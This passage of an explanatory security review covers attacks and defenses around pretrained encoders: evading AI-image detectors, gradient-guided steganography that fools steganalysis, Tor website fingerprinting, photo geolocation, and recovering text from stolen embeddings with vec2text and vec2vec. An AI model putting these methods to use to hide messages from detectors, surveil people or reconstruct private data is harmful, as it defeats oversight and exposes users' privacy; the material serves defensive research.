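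The defender could also switch encoders. With an encoder trained on two billion images, a UnivFD-style detector lost only 0.1% of its recall, the share of fakes it catches. Viswanath concludes that the side whose encoder learned from more data has the advantage. That advantage may not last, because the defender's encoder was also public and the test didn't include an attacker who had downloaded it.

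Defenders also have to detect images from customised versions of public generators. People have used LoRA to make more than 3,000 such versions of Stable Diffusion. Viswanath's group trained UnivFD on images from one version and found that its recall fell by an average of 42% on eight customised versions. Adding forensic frequency measurements to CLIP's general features reduced the average fall to 8%.

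### Detectors that help hide messages

A steganographer can use a detector's gradient to decide how to hide a message. Content-adaptive methods already give every possible change a penalty. In adversarial steganography, the software lowers the penalty for changes that push the detector's score towards "clean" and raises it for changes that push the score the other way. For example, if raising and lowering a pixel by one each have a penalty of 4 and the adjustment factor is 2, the change that pushes the score towards "clean" now has a penalty of 2 and the other has a penalty of 8. The software will therefore tend to choose the change that misleads the detector.

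In *Natias*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2024) wanted their images to fool other detectors besides the one guiding the changes. They reasoned that different detectors rely on many of the same features, so they targeted the features in the guiding detector's middle layers that most influenced its decision. In one test, with messages of 0.4 bits per pixel, the guide was CovNet, a network built for steganalysis. CovNet's accuracy was 47.3%, slightly worse than guessing, while four other detectors scored between 67% and 69%. After the researchers retrained CovNet on the altered images, it scored 81.2%.

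Using varied detectors and retraining them both help the defender, but retraining requires examples of the new images, and the steganographer can use the retrained detector to guide further embedding. Fan and colleagues trained their detectors specifically for steganalysis, so these results show how one capability can help both the steganographer and the defender, but do not show how general pretrained features affect either side.

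The defender seems to need less computing time. Sun and colleagues trained each detector in half an hour or less, and most needed about 1.5 milliseconds per image. Most networks for hiding one picture inside another took between 13.5 and 57 hours to train, and the best took 153. However, CLPSTNet, a method for hiding text, trained in 0.7 hours, and its recipients could recover 98.3% of the messages exactly.

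The defender's greater difficulty is getting the right training data. StegNet's F1 score for detecting a hiding method called DS fell from 0.99 on ALASKA II, the dataset it was trained on, to 0.03 on another collection of photographs. But DS, also trained on ALASKA II, recovered hidden pictures from the new photographs about as accurately as from those in ALASKA II.

Platforms can sometimes destroy a hidden message without detecting it. In a test with ten images per platform, hidden pictures survived uploading to X and Instagram, but Facebook's compression destroyed them. A steganographer who can predict the compression can train a method to withstand it, so Sun and colleagues suggest that platforms vary their compression at random.

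### Traffic features and surveillance

The person using a network traffic classifier may be the attacker. Website fingerprinting, for example, uses the sizes, timing and directions of encrypted packets to work out which sites someone visits. Choi (2026) points out in *FlowCLIP* that the same kind of classification supports intrusion detection.

Choi trained an encoder to match these traffic patterns with domain names, then froze it and trained a linear probe to choose among 1,915 classes of names. The probe learned from one week of traffic and was right 81.4% of the time in the second week and 69.6% in the fourth. It did much worse on rare domains, with a macro-F1 of 44.9% in the second week. The same network trained directly on the labels had similar accuracy, so the pretraining doesn't fully explain these results. On a separate dataset of Google services, however, the frozen features helped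 with traffic from human users, reaching a weighted F1 of 81.9%, compared with 71.2% for a network trained from scratch.

Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SCSM*, used a pretrained encoder against Tor, the network people use to hide which sites they visit. Their eavesdropper watches the link between a user and the first Tor relay but can't decrypt or alter anything. The researchers cut up and recombined unlabelled recordings of traffic, then pretrained the encoder to give similar features to different mixtures of the same recordings. An eavesdropper can then fine-tune it with a few labelled visits to each website of interest.

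Across six later weeks, SCSM placed the right site among its top three guesses 16.4% more often than the strongest competing attack did. Its macro-F1 was also 13.8% higher across four other datasets. These figures compare SCSM with other attacks, so they don't measure how likely a real eavesdropper is to identify the right site. But they show that needing little labelled data, the main advantage claimed for defenders, can help an eavesdropper just as much.

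Reuse therefore seems to help whoever is trying to recognise something, such as malware or a visit to a banned website, while public weights help whoever is trying to avoid recognition. Which side deserves protection varies from case to case.

### Identifying people and places

Image features can also support both forensics and surveillance. DINOv2 can support detectors of AI-generated images, and tests by Pulfer and colleagues showed that it can find other photographs of the same building. A journalist could use such a search to check where someone took a photograph, and a stalker could use it to find out where someone had been. An ordinary house would probably be harder to match than a landmark with many photographs online.

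A company that runs a model can limit face identification by having the model refuse such requests, as GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did in Zhang and colleagues' tests. That restriction doesn't apply to someone who runs an open face-recognition model on their own computer.

The attacks that help a deepfake evade a detector could also protect someone from an unwanted face search. In the same tests, the models that identify people usually failed to recognise the person in an altered photograph.

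### Recovering text from embeddings

Reusing features creates a privacy risk when companies store them. Search tools and chatbots often keep a list of features for each document, called an embedding, in a vector database. A company might delete the text and keep the embeddings, assuming nobody could turn them back into text.

Embedding inversion attacks reconstruct text from its embedding. Early attacks recovered only an unordered collection of words, according to *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025). In 2023, Morris and colleagues introduced vec2text, which can recover whole sentences. One model makes a first guess at the text from its embedding. The attacker embeds that guess, and a second model uses the difference between the two embeddings to revise it. The attacker repeats this until the guess's embedding stops getting closer to the original. In its best reported setting,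 vec2text recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly.

In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) tried vec2text on commercial encoders from OpenAI and Mistral and on the older open encoder GTR-base. They used short texts of 60 to 80 characters and allowed up to five revisions. The table gives the percentage of texts recovered exactly, ignoring capitalisation and surrounding spaces.

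| Kind of text | GTR-base | OpenAI | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related prompts | 14.8 | 47.4 | 31.6 |
| General prompts | 11.1 | 24.5 | 18.5 |
| Reworded general prompts | 8.1 | 19.8 | 12.6 |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0 | 14.4 | 9.9 |
| Short pieces of code | 6.0 | 9.8 | 7.0 |

The attacker needs the stolen embeddings, the name of the encoder and permission to send it text, but not its weights. Training the attack for the OpenAI encoder took about 62 hours on five graphics processors. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes a newer attack, Zero2Text, that avoids this training by having an existing language model propose sentences and choosing those whose embeddings best match the stolen ones.

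Health-related prompts may have been easiest because many follow stock patterns such as "What are the symptoms of...". Elaasar and Lopes didn't test how often the attack would guess the text without its embedding, so some matches may reflect predictable wording more than leaked information.

Clinical notes have proved much harder to recover. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) reports a score of 0.009 on real notes using ROUGE-L, which measures overlapping sequences of words and has a maximum of 1. The attack was trained on Wikipedia-style text, and further training on medical text raised the score only to 0.052.

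### Translating between embedding spaces

An attacker may steal a database of embeddings without knowing which encoder produced them. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, showed that this doesn't make the embeddings safe. Their method, vec2vec, translates them into the space of an encoder the attacker does have, without needing any text that both encoders have processed.

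A network can learn to line up the spaces of two encoders because encoders tend to arrange texts in similar patterns. If one encoder places texts A and B close together and C far away, another usually will too, even if it represents each text with completely different numbers. With enough texts, the whole pattern becomes distinctive enough to match the two spaces, much as someone could match two unlabelled maps of the same country.

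To train the translator, the attacker embeds ordinary text with their own encoder. They train a second network to distinguish translated embeddings from that encoder's real ones, and train the translator to make the two hard to tell apart. Training also penalises the translator if translating an embedding into the other space and back changes it, or if translation changes how similar two texts' embeddings are.

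After translation, the attacker can use inversion tools that work with their own encoder. Jha and colleagues recovered some information from up to 80% of a sample of 50 corporate emails and up to 67% of tweets, depending on the pair of encoders. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each reconstruction revealed anything about the original. The reconstructions were often garbled, but some included names, dates or financial details.

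The results on patient records suggest that hiding the encoder offers some protection. For each record, the researchers picked the ten closest matches from 2,673 disease descriptions. When the two encoders had different base networks, at least one match was correct for 9% to 36% of records, compared with 76% to 100% for someone with the original encoder. The success rate reached 90% for one pair of encoders with the same base network, but those embeddings gave 98% without translation because the two spaces were already compatible.

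The attacker also needs a large database of stolen embeddings. In one test, a translator matched 92% of test texts correctly when trained on a million embeddings, 81% with 50,000, and only 1% with 10,000. Translation to and from CLIP was generally less accurate.

Image embeddings can leak information too. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Leakage from Image Embeddings*, studied open and commercial encoders, including Google's Gemini. They first find a matrix *W* that makes

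*E*victim · *W* ≈ *E*attacker

where the two *E*s contain embeddings of the same images from the victim's encoder and the attacker's. They then use *W* to translate a stolen embedding, find the closest descriptive tags and have a language model turn the tags into a caption. This can reveal what a private photograph shows without reconstructing it. Chen and colleagues also cite studies that reconstructed faces from face-recognition embeddings, which is a more direct threat to someone's identity.

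### When most alarms are false

Defenders can also struggle when nobody is attacking the detector, because misuse is usually rare. Suppose a detector is right on 94.9% of real images and 94.6% of fakes, and 1% of uploaded images are fake. Among 10,000 uploads, it catches about 95 of the 100 fakes. It also flags 5.1% of the 9,900 real images, or about 505. The share of its alarms that are correct is

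(0.946 × 0.01) / (0.946 × 0.01 + 0.051 × 0.99) ≈ 0.158

or about 16%. A platform that automatically removed every flagged image would delete more than five real images for each fake.

Catching every fake would raise the share of alarms that are correct to only about 17%. Reducing the false alarm rate from 5.1% to 1% would raise it to about 49%. If a second detector had the same accuracy and made its mistakes independently, about 78% of the images that both flagged would be fake. Two detectors that share an encoder will probably make many of the same mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller.

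Surveillance is also less reliable when its target is rare. With the same error rates, an eavesdropper looking for visits to a site that accounts for 1% of traffic would be wrong in about five of every six alarms, and people would be wrongly suspected as a result.

### Open and closed weights

Open weights let attackers calculate gradients directly, but they also let defenders attack their own systems, look for backdoors and train the encoder to be more robust. A company that uses a closed encoder through a paid service depends on the provider for much of this work. However, nobody can recall open weights once someone finds a serious weakness.

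Closed weights make attacks harder, but attackers can still combine several surrogate models, as they did against the commercial detector HIVE. Closed weights also do little to protect stolen embeddings if the attacker can query the encoder. The provider could block suspicious queries, but an attacker using vec2vec doesn't need to query the encoder.

A possible compromise is to build a detector from a public encoder and private training data. Outside researchers can examine the encoder, while attackers know less about the finished detector. In Musso and colleagues' tests, keeping the training data private made attacks on a frozen CLIP detector somewhat less successful, but most still worked.

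### What developers and users can do

An easy first step is to record which encoder and version each system uses. When someone discovers a backdoor in a public encoder, a company without such a record may not know which of its systems are affected. This recommendation is inferred from the evidence on inherited weaknesses, not from an experiment.

Developers can also use related surrogates to attack their own detectors. Viswanath recommends testing new defences with the $10 attack, which is cheap enough to run regularly. Mamede and colleagues' study of 60 deepfake detectors suggests including surrogates that share the detector's design, pretraining or training data. Testing with a single unrelated surrogate could make a detector look much safer than it is.

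De Rosa and colleagues recommend combining different kinds of encoder, because the detectors they tested relied on different image frequencies. The steganography results partly support this, since images designed to fool CovNet were less successful against other detectors. However, Sun and colleagues warn that combining detectors takes more resources and doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar images or hiding methods. An attacker can also target several encoders at once.

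Elaasar and Lopes recommend access controls for stored embeddings and limits on how long companies keep them, both based on how sensitive the original text is. Their recovery rates are good evidence that embeddings need this protection. They also suggest investigating whether adding noise to the embeddings or shortening them would help, but didn't test either.

Deleting an embedding from a database may not erase it from disk. *Ghost Vectors* describes databases that only mark embeddings as deleted, so someone with access to the storage can still retrieve them. Developers therefore need to check that deletion erases the data.

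Encryption also has limits. *More Than You Expect!* (2026) describes attacks on encrypted vector searches that work by observing which records the database retrieves together. Records about similar subjects tend to appear in the same results, so an observer with some background knowledge can infer a record's label or the subject of a search without decrypting anything.

People who want to hide which websites they visit can use tools that add dummy packets, delay real ones or split traffic across several Tor routes. These tools change the patterns that fingerprinting relies on, but Deng and colleagues assume that an eavesdropper who knows which tool someone uses can collect a few labelled examples and adapt to it.
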